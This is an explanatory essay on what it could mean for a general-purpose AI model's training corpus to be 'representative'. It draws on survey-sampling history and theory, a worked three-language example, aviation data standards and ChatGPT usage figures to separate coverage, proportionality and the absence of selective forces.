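# What it could mean for a general-purpose AI model's training data to be representative

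## Training corpora, samples and populations

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, from translating a letter to writing computer code, and has no single use fixed in advance. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. Most of a model's abilities come from the text its developer trained it on, and legislators, engineers and researchers have asked that this text be "representative". The word suggests the statistical idea of a small sample that stands for a large population, but that idea only partly fits a collection of training text.

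### How a developer makes a model and its corpus

Training has two main phases. In *pretraining*, the developer trains the model to predict each next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, the *pretraining corpus*. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make the token that actually followed more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal about how people argue and write software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a "base model".

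In *post-training*, which follows pretraining, the developer uses chosen examples, feedback or rewards to shape how the model behaves, for instance so that it answers a question rather than continuing with similar questions. The developer uses far less data than in pretraining, and it comes from different people. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example of a widely known set of preference judgments for which Peking University hired 28 annotators. Even if a pretraining corpus represented its population very well, the finished model could still lean towards the judgments of a few dozen people.

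A developer builds the pretraining corpus in roughly these stages, though the order varies:

- Crawling: a program follows links from page to page and saves the text it finds.
- Licensing: the developer pays or bargains for text that a crawler cannot reach or may not copy, such as a publisher's archive.
- Filtering: rules and classifiers drop unwanted documents, among them spam, pages in the wrong language and text that a *quality filter* scores as poor.
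- Removing duplicates: software finds identical and nearly identical documents and discards the extra copies, which, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a model would otherwise tend to memorise.
- Weighting: the developer sets the *data mixture*, the share of training that each source, subject or language receives, by repeating some documents and leaving out others.
- Adding synthetic text: the developer has another model write new documents, often by turning existing ones into questions and answers.

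*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens of web pages, code, PDF documents and synthetic text. Its developers kept only web pages that a classifier confidently labelled English or Chinese. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), who published their data along with their model, made a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of about 9 trillion. They then added a stage of 100 billion tokens, more than half of it synthetic. Some of that stage consisted of instructions and worked reasoning, so the line between pretraining and post-training is less sharp than the names suggest.

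### The same problem in an opinion poll

Pollsters have settled terms for sampling from a population, and a real poll is the easiest way to explain them. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) describes one from start to finish.

The *population* is everyone the pollster wants to learn about, here adults in the United States. The *sampling frame* is the list the pollster draws from, here the Postal Service's file of addresses. The *unit* is whatever the pollster draws or counts. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Basic Survey Design* notes that a survey can have two, a selection unit and a reporting unit. Pew's contractor selected addresses but needed answers from individuals, so in households with several adults it asked for the one with the next birthday. The *sample* is the part of the population that the pollster observes. The contractor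 wrote to 19,860 addresses and got 5,511 completed interviews.

The *weight* is the number that fixes how much each answer counts, and it needs a little arithmetic. The contractor deliberately drew too many addresses from some neighbourhoods. One group of heavily Hispanic areas, where most residents had no education beyond high school, held 1.4% of all addresses but received 9.5% of the letters. The largest group of areas held 57.8% of addresses and received 42.2%. An address in the first group therefore had about nine times the chance of selection of an address in the second. To undo this, the pollster gives each respondent a base weight that is the inverse of the chance of selection. If respondent *i* had chance π<sub>i</sub>, the weight is w<sub>i</sub> = 1/π<sub>i</sub>, and the estimated share of people who agree with some statement is

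Σ w<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub> / Σ w<sub>i</sub>,

where y<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a respondent who agrees and 0 for one who does not. (Pew also corrects for the number of adults at the address.) A second adjustment then shifts the weights until the sample matches official figures on age, education, race, region, the 2024 vote and several other things. For a result near 50%, Pew puts the margin of error at 1.8 percentage points either way.

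An unbalanced sample can still be sound. Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that sampling theory does not require every unit to have the same chance of inclusion. The statistician only needs to know the chances and be able to use them to weight the data.

### From the poll to the corpus

Linguists already describe text collections in these terms. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) treats a variety of language as a population of texts, defined by who produced them, in what setting and when. Examples include twentieth-century Scottish novels by women and the whole English language. A corpus is a sample from such a population. Grieve and colleagues add that any collection of texts represents some variety, even if it is only the narrowest one that includes them all. For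 example, a few emails and transcripts from Great Britain represent British English, "just not very well".

On this mapping, the population is a body of texts. The frame is the store the developer draws from, often Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sample is what remains in the corpus after filtering, and a document's weight is the number of times it appears in training.

The unit is a harder problem. A crawler selects web addresses, a filter keeps or drops documents, and the developer reports tokens, but people who care about representation usually have authors or speakers in mind. Pew can get from home addresses to adults because it asks how many adults live at each one. A developer has no such step, even though one person may have written ten thousand of the pages and a single encyclopedia article may have two hundred authors.

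No one has a sampling frame for human text, meaning a list of all of it from which to draw a sample. Common Crawl began from seed addresses that volunteers supplied in 2008, and Ziems and colleagues say that it "is not a random sample of the internet". Private letters, most conversation and anything behind a login had no chance of being included, and no one knows what chance other text had. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) calls web-scale corpora "opportunistic samples", in contrast to the collections that linguists design to represent a particular variety of language.

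Training corpora still seem to be samples, however large they grow, for the reason given in *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021). A reviewer of the paper claimed that corpora are now too large to be samples, calling the training sets "the entire data universe". The paper answers that this universe would have to be everything people have said or written, which nobody could lawfully or decently collect.

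It would be unfair to hold corpora to a standard that polls don't meet either. About 70% of the households that Pew's contractor tried to reach never answered, and nobody knows how likely each household was to answer. But Pew can adjust its sample to bring it closer to official census figures, such as the share of adults who are over 65 or finished college. No such figures exist for text, so a developer who finds that 3% of the corpus is poetry has nothing to compare that share with.

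### A number and a predictor

Pollsters and developers also want different things from their data. A pollster wants a number, and the weighted average above *is* the number. A developer wants a predictor. Write ℓ<sub>i</sub>(θ) for the model's total error in predicting document *i* when its parameters are θ. Pretraining looks for the θ that makes

Σ w<sub>i</sub>ℓ<sub>i</sub>(θ) / Σ w<sub>i</sub>

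small. The formula has the same shape as the pollster's, but nobody wants its value for its own sake. People want the model that comes out of the search, and they will use it on text that was never in the sum.

A pollster who finds a mistake in the survey weights can recalculate the result in an afternoon, but a developer who finds a similar mistake in the training data has to train the model again or try to correct it with later training. A share that is wrong for estimating an average also need not be wrong for training a model to predict text. Suppose Portuguese makes up 2% of a corpus and 4% of the population. An estimate of how much people write in Portuguese will be off by half. But a model that reads a Portuguese sentence only has to predict more Portuguese, and its ability to do so depends largely on whether it saw enough of the language to learn it. The amount can still be too small.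 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists weaker performance in languages that are less common in the training data as a current limitation.

Survey weights bring a sample closer to the population, whereas developers choose weights that deliberately move it away to improve test scores. Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small models, each on a different mixture of data, tested them on a set of tasks, and fitted a statistical model to predict the test results of any mixture. They then picked the mixture with the best predicted average, subject to limits on how often they would repeat a source. For web pages, this greatly raised the share of science, mathematics and software. Within each subject, they repeated the text that their quality classifier scored highest, up to seven times, and discarded the lowest-scoring text.

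Synthetic text further weakens the comparison between a corpus and a sample. *K2-V2* (2025) reports generating roughly 950 billion words of questions and answers from documents its developers already had. The new text has sources, but no member of the population wrote it. In polling, filling in extra questionnaires on respondents' behalf would be misconduct.

Some researchers propose to estimate survey results by putting the questions to a language model instead of human respondents. For this use, it matters whether the training data are a representative sample of the population being surveyed. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) develops a theory of when this could work. The theory assumes that the training data are independent draws from the target population, which the paper calls an idealisation because real corpora are "convenience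 samples with complex selection biases".

### Three claims a developer might make

Suppose a developer calls a corpus representative and someone asks in what way. Here are three answers the developer might give.

"It covers 100 languages" is a claim of *coverage*, meaning that every group on some list is present in a usable amount. A corpus can meet this standard whatever each language's share. If 99 of the languages had a million tokens each, they would together make up less than 0.002% of a six-trillion-token corpus. Whether a million tokens is a usable amount is a separate question.

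Someone who says a training corpus "mirrors the web" is claiming *proportionality*, which means that each group's share of the corpus matches its share of the population. The population here is the web, not humanity.

A developer who says "We did not select by viewpoint" is asserting the *absence of selective forces*, or at least of one such force. The claim is about what the developer did, so nobody can confirm it just by reading the corpus.

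A corpus can cover 100 languages, mirror the web, or be free of selection by viewpoint, and any one of these can be true without the other two. If a developer collects a fixed quantity of text in each of 100 languages but removes political opinions it dislikes, the corpus covers the languages but does not mirror the web, and the developer has selected by viewpoint. If a developer takes every patent in a single English-language archive, it has not selected by viewpoint, but the corpus covers only one language and does not mirror the web. A developer could also build a small corpus in a dozen languages by sorting pages by political outlook and filling a quota for each outlook, so that the final shares match the web's. That corpus mirrors the web in outlook *because* the developer selected by viewpoint.

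The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller distinguished these senses of "representative" and several others in 1979. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) treats covering the range of possible inputs and mimicking the population as opposed aims in building a dataset.

### Who asks, and why

Legislators ask for representative data mainly where a system helps make decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job. They worry that the system will misjudge people from groups that rarely appear in its training data.

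Standards bodies and the engineers who work with them treat representativeness as a safety question. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) wrote *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* for a working group of aviation, railway and car manufacturers. Data, not written instructions, determine how a machine-learning component behaves, so an inspector cannot establish that it is safe by reading the program and has to ask whether the data match the conditions of use. They therefore define the population as every observation that could arise in the field of application. They concede that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents this population without knowing how the population is distributed, and their group disagreed over whether only the test data should have to be representative. The requirement is even harder to meet for a general-purpose model, which, unlike these components, has no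 defined field of application.

Grieve and colleagues trace two harms that concern critics of bias to the training corpus. The first is that a model may serve some users poorly. For example, a model trained only on American English is more likely to misread a British user who writes *boot* for the trunk of a car. The second is stereotyping, which they attribute partly to the corpus describing some groups in other people's words and seldom in their own.

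Researchers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with people's values and expectations, have a more ambitious reason for wanting representative data. Grieve and colleagues argue that a society's values show in how its members use language, so a corpus with a proper balance of dialects and settings would bring a model closer to the values of the whole society than to those of one group within it. They acknowledge that some English texts are racist, and that a model trained on a faithful sample of English will sometimes produce racist text. To remedy this, they suggest giving extra weight to the language of groups that have been disadvantaged, or whose outlook society wants to encourage. This replaces proportionality with someone's judgment about which outlooks deserve encouragement.

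## Choosing a sense of "representative"

### Kiaer's miniature and Neyman's method

In 1895 Anders Nicolai Kiaer, the director of Norway's statistical bureau, told a meeting of the International Statistical Institute in Berne that a government could learn about its people by studying a small part of the population chosen to be an "approximate miniature" of the whole. He called this the representative method. According to Brewer's *The First Controversy*, Kiaer had been running such surveys for about fifteen years, but most statisticians believed that only a complete census could produce useful information, and they received the idea badly.

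Investigators were already studying parts of populations. *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) describes the "monograph" studies of the period, in which investigators looked for typical people and avoided extreme ones, relying on the statistician Adolphe Quetelet's idea of an "average man". Kiaer wanted the extremes included. A government deciding how much relief to pay the poor needs to know how incomes vary, and it cannot learn that from one typical family.

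Chasalow and Levy's history of the concept describes two ways Kiaer made his miniature. In one survey he chose people by arbitrary rules, such as the first letter of their surname, so that nobody could favour a particular class or occupation. In another he used the census to fix how many people to take from each county, chose districts to match the country's main industries, and told his interviewers to visit rich and poor houses as well as middling ones. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, points out that a fair procedure and a good likeness do not always go together. Selecting by surname can turn up too many fishermen by chance, and an interviewer can fill a quota of poor households by visiting only the ones nearest the road.

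Statisticians argued for decades about whether to prefer random or purposive selection. In *random* selection, chance alone decides who is in the sample. In *purposive* selection, the statistician picks groups that together match the population on some known figures, called controls, and hopes that they also match it on things nobody has measured. This can work very well. For example, one could estimate the average length of people's right arms by measuring a few people whose left arms are of average length. In 1925 the International Statistical Institute accepted sampling and left the choice between the two methods to the investigator.

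A year later the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose data for uses that nobody could yet name, much as developers of a general-purpose model do. Officials were about to destroy the original sheets of the 1921 census and wanted to keep about 15% for future research. Gini and Galvani chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics, including the birth rate, matched the national averages. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) reports that those seven averages agreed well, but the averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly. The spread of values around the average agreed even less well, even for the seven characteristics used to choose the districts. Gini and Galvani came to doubt that "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning.

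Neyman thought that it had, but chose to define something else, a representative *method* of sampling. Let X be the quantity that the statistician wants to know, such as average income. For every sample S that the method could produce, the statistician calculates an interval from X<sub>1</sub>(S) to X<sub>2</sub>(S). The method is representative if

P(X<sub>1</sub>(S) ≤ X ≤ X<sub>2</sub>(S)) ≥ c

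for a level c chosen in advance, say 0.99, *whatever* the unknown properties of the population. Random selection within groups meets this condition. Purposive selection does not, because its accuracy depends on an assumption about the population: that the quantity of interest rises or falls in a straight line with the controls. When Neyman plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, the line was "far from being straight".

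On this definition, a representative method can produce a lopsided sample. Pew's deliberate oversampling of some neighbourhoods would have passed if everyone had answered. Later textbooks also tied the word to the chance of selection. Langer (2010) quotes a 1952 textbook that says a sample can be representative only if every part of the population had some chance of being in it, and a 1959 textbook that requires random selection. A corpus built from a web crawl meets neither requirement.

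Two of Neyman's arguments are still relevant to corpora. One is about the size of the units sampled. He compared a statistician who picks 29 huge districts to a gambler who stakes a hundred pounds on a single bet when he could have made a hundred small ones. A developer who adds a few enormous archives whole is in a similar position, because although the corpus may hold a billion documents, its make-up depends on a few dozen decisions about which archives to take.

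The other argument concerns each group's share of the sample. Suppose group *i* has M<sub>i</sub> units, and the quantity being estimated has standard deviation S<sub>i</sub> within the group. For a sample of fixed size, the estimate is most precise when the number drawn from each group is proportional to M<sub>i</sub>S<sub>i</sub>, so a group that varies a lot should get more than its proportional share. But S<sub>i</sub> depends on which quantity is being estimated. If nobody knows how people will use the sample, adjusting for a wrong guess at S<sub>i</sub> can make the estimates worse than not adjusting, and Neyman's advice is to draw in proportion to the groups' sizes. This may be the best argument in sampling theory for a proportional general-purpose corpus. But it concerns the precision of averages over the whole population, and most users of a model care whether it works on their own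 text.

### Six uses of the word

The four papers that Kruskal and Mosteller published in 1979 and 1980 distinguish six uses of "representative", which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard summarise. Three of them are already familiar: coverage, proportionality and the absence of selective forces. Each of the six has an easy counterpart in talk about training corpora:

- Unsupported acclaim: the speaker praises the data and gives no reason. A developer writes that a corpus is "representative of human knowledge" and compares it with nothing.
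- Absence of selective forces: a developer numbers the pages of a crawl in random order and keeps the first million.
- Miniature, or proportionality: Spanish makes up 5% of the pages in the crawl and 5% of the corpus.
- Typical case: one item stands for its kind. A developer prints a single forum thread to show readers what the forum part of the corpus is like.
- Coverage: the corpus has a usable amount of text in each official language of the European Union.
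- A vague term made precise later: a paper promises "a representative sample of the web" in its summary, and its methods section states which crawl, which months and what rule of selection.

Typical cases are the least suitable for judging a whole corpus, because a typical item shows only the middle of its group, and someone has to decide what the middle is. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Robert and Helen Lynd. The Lynds wanted a town "as representative as possible" of American life, but also sought one with few Black or foreign-born residents, and left Black pupils' answers out of a table of schoolchildren's opinions. Many readers took the book as a description of the whole country. A developer could make the same mistake by treating edited standard English as typical English and everything else as noise.

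Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard counted how often the six uses occur in 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two large AI conferences in 2021, NeurIPS and ICCV (a computer vision conference). They added a category for synthetic data made to imitate real data and another for papers that didn't specify a sense. A paper could fall into several categories.

| Sense | NeurIPS (108 papers) | ICCV (32 papers) | Total (140) |
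|---|---|---|---|
| Reference to a sampling method | 108 | 30 | 138 |
| Coverage | 66 | 27 | 93 |
| Selective forces, absent or present | 41 | 7 | 48 |
| Miniature | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Synthetic imitation | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Typical case | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Unsupported acclaim | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| No sense given | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two thirds of the papers used "representative" in the sense of coverage and fewer than a fifth in the sense of proportionality, although readers who know the word from opinion polls will probably think of proportionality first. Most of the 48 papers that mentioned selective forces acknowledged them in their own data. One team wrote that its volunteers came from a single university and were mostly young. The acclaim was sometimes extravagant, as when the documentation for a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia described it as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive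 information". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suspect that coverage is popular partly because a widely used documentation form includes a question about whether a dataset is representative and gives geographic coverage as the example. The counts show that experts who read the same conference papers use the word in different senses, but the datasets' subjects ranged from mosquitoes to sewing patterns, so the counts cannot show how developers of pretraining corpora use it.

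### Three languages

Coverage, proportionality and the absence of selective forces are the senses of "representative" that matter most for a corpus. Their differences are easier to see in an invented world where text exists in only three languages.

| Language | Existing text (billions of tokens) | Share of text | Share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90% | 50% |
| B | 90 | 9% | 30% |
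| C | 10 | 1% | 20% |

A developer collects all of it, a trillion tokens, and calls the corpus representative.

#### Coverage

Let n<sub>g</sub> be the amount of text from group *g* in the corpus, and let *m* be the smallest amount that counts as usable. The corpus covers a list of groups if n<sub>g</sub> ≥ m for every group on the list. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a very weak version that requires only one item from each group. That would hardly be enough for training, so a claim of coverage needs a value for *m* and a reason for choosing it. If 10 billion tokens are enough to learn a language from, the developer's corpus covers all three.

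We can infer from this that the model had some C text to learn from, and that a researcher could study that text separately. If the model handles C badly, a lack of text becomes a less likely explanation.

A reader can't infer anything about shares from this claim, or assume that the text in C resembles what speakers of C write. The 10 billion tokens could consist of scripture and badly translated shopping pages. The claim also applies only to the groups on the list, so a corpus that covers A, B and C may contain nothing in the dialect that half the speakers of C use at home.

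#### Proportionality

Let p<sub>g</sub> be group *g*'s share of the target population and q<sub>g</sub> its share of the corpus. The corpus is proportional if q<sub>g</sub> = p<sub>g</sub> for every group.

The developer's corpus is exactly proportional to existing text but far from proportional to speakers. Language C has 20% of the speakers and 1% of the tokens. To match the speakers without repeating any text, the developer could use all 10 billion tokens of C but only 25 billion of A and 15 billion of B. That corpus would have 50 billion tokens and leave out 95% of the existing text. To match the speakers and keep a trillion tokens, the developer would have to drop 400 billion tokens of A and show the model the B text more than three times and the C text twenty times.

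One can read the population's averages off a proportional corpus if a further condition holds. Suppose the share of documents that mention religion is μ<sub>g</sub> in group *g* of the population and m<sub>g</sub> in group *g* of the corpus. The population's average is Σ p<sub>g</sub>μ<sub>g</sub> and the corpus's is Σ q<sub>g</sub>m<sub>g</sub>, where p<sub>g</sub> and q<sub>g</sub> are the group's shares of the population and the corpus. When the corpus is proportional, the two averages agree if m<sub>g</sub> = μ<sub>g</sub> in every group, meaning that the text within each language mentions religion at the right rate. Matching the proportions of languages does nothing to ensure this. Gini and Galvani's sample matched the population on seven characteristics but was still wrong on an eighth.

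A proportional corpus may also hold too little of a small group to be useful. If the smallest group has share p<sub>min</sub>, a corpus can be proportional and cover every group only if its total size N satisfies

N ≥ m / p<sub>min</sub>.

In the invented world, a trillion tokens are just enough for a corpus proportional to text shares when *m* is 10 billion. But if a language had 0.001% of the world's text and a model needed a billion tokens to learn it, a proportional corpus would need 100 trillion tokens, about five times as many as JoyAI-LLM Flash was trained on.

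#### Absence of selective forces

Training data is representative in the full sense if every item has the same chance of inclusion. In a narrower and more common sense, an item's chance of inclusion only has to be independent of one named feature, such as viewpoint.

A corpus of all existing text meets the full condition trivially, because every document was certain to be in it. Suppose instead that the developer draws 1,000 documents, each with an equal chance, and that documents are about equally long in all three languages. The expected number in C is 10. The actual number will usually be between 4 and 17, and about one draw in fifteen will contain five or fewer. The selection isn't biased against C, but no one could learn the language from so few documents, or even say much about them. A draw of a million documents would contain about 10,000 in C, give or take 200. A large equal-chance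 draw is therefore very nearly proportional to text, but it provides coverage only of groups that are large enough.

Unlike the other two senses, an equal-chance draw allows inferences about features that nobody thought to check. If the developer later wonders how many of the trillion tokens are poetry, the draw gives an estimate and a margin of error. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Margaret Hogg, who argued that only a random sample justifies drawing conclusions about features one cannot test from those one has tested. The chances may be unequal, as in Pew's poll, if they are known. A researcher could draw 333 documents from each language, then weight the results 90 to 9 to 1 to describe all text, or 50 to 30 to 20 to count each language by its speakers.

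The claim does not support confidence in any one random sample. Zhao gives the example of the US National Comorbidity Survey, a study of mental illness that came as close to random selection as its organisers could manage. Its core sample was 47.5% male, compared with 49.1% of the population. The organisers corrected the difference by giving men more weight, so people who trust random selection evidently still want the sample to resemble the population.

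The narrow claim, "We did not select by viewpoint", supports even less, because it covers only viewpoint and only the developer's own choices. In the invented world, there is 36 times as much text per speaker in A as in C, and schooling, money and internet access could all have produced that gap before anyone built a corpus. A rule that never mentions viewpoint can also select by it, if people who hold some view mostly write on sites that the rule excludes. The harm to an estimate depends on the correlation between inclusion and the thing estimated, which statisticians call the data defect correlation.

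#### The price of choosing one

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared proportionality and coverage on a small problem. They used census records of about 196,000 people in California to predict income from nine features, including age, education and race. They trained one model on a sample of about 31,000 people that matched the full training data by age, sex and race, and another on a sample of the same size that favoured people with unusual combinations of features.

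The model trained on the miniature did almost as well as the one trained on the full data, with a mean squared error of 0.7915 against 0.7912. The coverage sample led to an error of 0.8321, about 5% higher, but the model trained on it scored better on two measures of fairness between White people, who made up 62% of the records, and Native Americans, who made up 0.9%. Another coverage method, which picks people who differ as much as possible from one another, raised the error by only about 1% but improved the fairness scores less.

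These figures may not apply to language models. The experiment used linear regression, which fits everyone with the same few coefficients, so improving the fit for rare kinds of people worsens it for common ones. A model with billions of parameters has more room to learn each group separately, so coverage may reduce its accuracy on common groups by less.

### Why no corpus is representative in every respect

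A developer who would rather not choose may hope for a corpus that is a miniature in all respects. Kiaer had the same hope, and imagined a large barrel and a small one. If samples taken from both in every direction showed the same mixture, he thought, one could draw conclusions about the large barrel by studying the small one closely. Chasalow and Levy call this the ideal of universal representativeness. It appeals to developers of general-purpose models because nobody knows in advance what users will ask.

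Simple arithmetic defeats it. Suppose the developer cares about 100 languages, 10 eras, 20 genres, 10 regions and 5 viewpoints. Every combination is a cell, for example conservative newspaper columns in Portuguese from Angola in the 1990s, and the number of cells is

100 × 10 × 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000,000.

A corpus of six trillion tokens has an average of six million per cell, but the text would be spread very unevenly. A few cells, such as recent American web pages in English, would take up much of the corpus, while a great many would hold a few pages or none. Some cells would be empty because no such text was ever written, such as blog posts from the eighteenth century.

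The list is also far too short. It omits the writer's age, sex, religion, education and occupation, and whether the text is a joke. Every further yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cells, so twenty more would bring the total to about a trillion. If documents average a thousand tokens, the corpus contains six billion documents, so more than 99% of the cells would be empty whatever the developer did.

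Matching each feature separately does not ensure that their combinations match. A corpus could have the right share of Portuguese and the right share of text from the 1990s, but no Portuguese from the 1990s. A model trained on it might well learn to associate Portuguese only with the present and older text only with English.

Even a very large random sample will not match the population in every cell. It gives a valid 95% interval for any single cell, but across a million cells, about 50,000 of those intervals will miss the true value. To check the match in every cell, the developer would also need to know the full population, which would make the sample unnecessary.

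People who work with real data run into this limit early. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard had well over a hundred thousand training records, but they matched their miniature on only three features, which gave 54 cells, because finer cells would have held too few people. They also cite an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Its makers found they could balance one attribute at a time.

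So someone has to decide which features count. Zhao defends the miniature, arguing that a sample should match the population on the features that bear on the question being asked, and that researchers should state which features they think those are so that others can object. Surveyors seldom do this. The US study of mental illness adjusted its sample for sex, age, marital status, race, education, region and how urban an area was. A similar German survey adjusted for sex, age, marital status and employment, and an Australian one did not adjust at all. None of the three gave much reason for its choice. The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder task, because there is no single question to use in deciding which features are relevant.

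### Whether to drop the word

Zhao reports that some researchers would stop talking about representation and speak only of random selection. There is a good case for this, because survey statisticians already have exact terms for most of what they need, such as "probability sample" or "stratified sample with proportional allocation". "Representative" mainly adds a tone of approval, and lay readers are likely to take it as a guarantee about the particular data in front of them, which no sampling method can give.

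The history of polling supports the complaint. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received 2.4 million replies to its election poll and predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt with 57% of the vote. Roosevelt won with 62%. George Gallup, whose polls were much smaller, told the public that what mattered was how representative a sample was, and he was right that a large sample had not made the *Digest*'s prediction accurate. But the word "representative" gave the early Gallup polls more authority than their samples fully justified. Chasalow and Levy relate that these polls had too few women, immigrants, African Americans and people with low incomes, perhaps partly because such people did not fit the pollsters' idea of a voter.

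For a training corpus, however, "random" cannot replace "representative", because there is no list of all text to draw from. If random selection were the only standard, developers could say only that their corpus doesn't meet it. Zhao makes a similar point about psychology. When random selection is the only standard and nobody can meet it, researchers have no guide to improving a poor sample and settle for whoever is easiest to recruit, usually their own students. A developer who asks "representative of whom, and in what respect?" at least has a way to find out that C needs more text.

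Most of those who have studied the word "representative" would keep using it, but with conditions. Chasalow and Levy advise using it sparingly and conclude that it "can rarely stand alone". In *Protecting the integrity of survey research*, Jamieson, Lupia and colleagues (2023) recommend that nobody call weighted survey data a "representative sample" without stating the assumptions behind the weights. They acknowledge that survey researchers still disagree about what makes a sample representative. Kruskal and Mosteller were content to use the word as a vague term if a description of the sampling method followed. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard want writers to say first which kind of representativeness the data are meant to have, and then to document the method.

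That last rule suits corpora best. Even with detailed documentation of the filters, a reader can't tell whether a corpus is good without knowing what it was supposed to match. In the three-language world, the developer could write: "The corpus contains all known text in A, B and C. Its shares match existing text but not speakers. C has a fifth of the speakers and 1% of the tokens." This description is clear without the word "representative". A developer who has to answer a law that uses the word can't avoid it, but can put these sentences next to it.

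## Saying what the corpus is meant to represent

The corpus of languages A, B and C was exactly proportional to the existing text in each language but far from proportional to the number of speakers, so anyone calling it proportional has to specify which they mean. Similarly, anyone who claims that data are representative needs to specify what they represent. This is easiest when a system has only one job, as some aviation software does.

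### A system with one job

Collision-avoidance software tells a pilot to climb, descend or turn when another aircraft comes too close. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects anyone who builds such software with machine learning to define its *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions in which it should work safely and therefore the inputs it may receive. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA then asks for data that are complete, meaning they span the combinations of conditions in the domain, and representative, meaning they follow the distribution that the domain's definition prescribes. Completeness is roughly coverage and representativeness is roughly proportionality, with the operational design domain defining the population that the data should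 represent.

The developer still needs a source for that distribution, and Stefani and colleagues rank the options. For each parameter, such as the speed of the other aircraft, engineers should use real-world records if good ones exist. Otherwise, they should turn to reference simulations, then to a physically reasonable assumption, then to expert judgment or an industry standard. If none of these is available, they should flag the parameter as undefined.

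Even here, someone had to choose the population. Stefani and colleagues tried their method on simulated near-collisions. A proportional sample of ordinary flying would contain hardly any near-collisions, so it would be of little use for software that matters only when two aircraft get too close.

To compare data with a target, they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the target share of category *x* and Q(x) is its share of the data, the divergence is

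Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)).

It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows quickly when the data underrepresent something common in the target. EASA sets no threshold, so Stefani and colleagues suggest their own scale, on which values below 0.05 are excellent and values of 0.5 or more are failures.

The three-language corpus gets both grades. Against existing text, its divergence is 0. Against speakers, using natural logarithms, it is

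0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.09) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.01) ≈ 0.67.

The developer of a general-purpose model can't copy the aviation procedure, because the nearest equivalent to an operational design domain would be "whatever people type", which gives a range of inputs but no distribution over them. (EU law relies on a concept similar to the operational design domain, a system's "intended purpose".) An engineer who followed the order of preference above would flag almost every parameter as undefined.

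### Six candidate populations

People who ask for representative data usually have a population in mind, but not always the same one. These populations consist of different things, so each favours different people's text.

| Population | Unit | Who gains weight | Sampling frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | A person | People in populous countries, and people who write little | Censuses list people but not their texts |
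| Speakers of each language | A speaker | Languages with many speakers and little text | Estimates of numbers, but no list |
| All text ever written | A document or a word | Prolific writers, organisations and automated publishers | None; catalogues cover some published work |
| Text as people read it | One reading of one text | Popular authors, large newspapers and websites | None; sales, loans and traffic figures cover part |
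| The model's users | A user | People who have access and already find the model useful | The provider's account records |
| The tasks people give the model | A request | Heavy users, and whatever they ask for most | The provider's logs, for past requests only |

Representing all people, which may sound like the fairest choice, would require a developer to decide how many words each person gets and to find out who wrote what. Even careful compilers struggle to find out who wrote what. The British National Corpus is a collection of about 100 million words assembled in the early 1990s. According to the *BNC User Reference Guide*, its compilers could not establish the author's age for 75% of the words in the written part, or the author's sex for 41%. A web crawl provides far less information about authors. Hundreds of millions of adults cannot write, so their words could enter a corpus only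 through recordings of their speech.

Setting each language's share by its number of speakers is easier for the developer, because software can usually identify a document's language. But this method doesn't distinguish among speakers of the same language, so a few newspapers in Dhaka could fill the whole Bengali share.

A corpus meant to represent all text ever written favours whoever writes most. An online shop that generates a million product pages counts for more than a village whose people write only to one another. A corpus that mirrors the web represents only part of all the text ever written.

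### Who uses a chatbot, and for what

A chatbot's provider has records of its users and their requests, which make a better sampling frame than any of the other populations has. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues, some of them OpenAI economists, used software to classify a large sample of conversations from the consumer versions of ChatGPT. By July 2025, about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were using these versions each week. Among users who had given an adult age, those under 26 sent nearly half the messages, although only about a sixth of the world's adults are that young.

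The users also changed quickly. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, about 80% had typically masculine first names, but by mid-2025 slightly fewer than half did. A corpus matched to the early users would no longer have matched ChatGPT's users by then.

Requests for practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, while programming accounted for only about 4% of messages. The developers of Olmo 3 raised the share of software in their data mixture, which a developer trying to match these figures would probably not have done, though learning from code might help a model with other tasks too. About two thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied, for example by editing or translating it. The web has plenty of finished articles but few drafts with an editor's corrections beside them, so training data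 that matched the web exactly would still represent this kind of work poorly.

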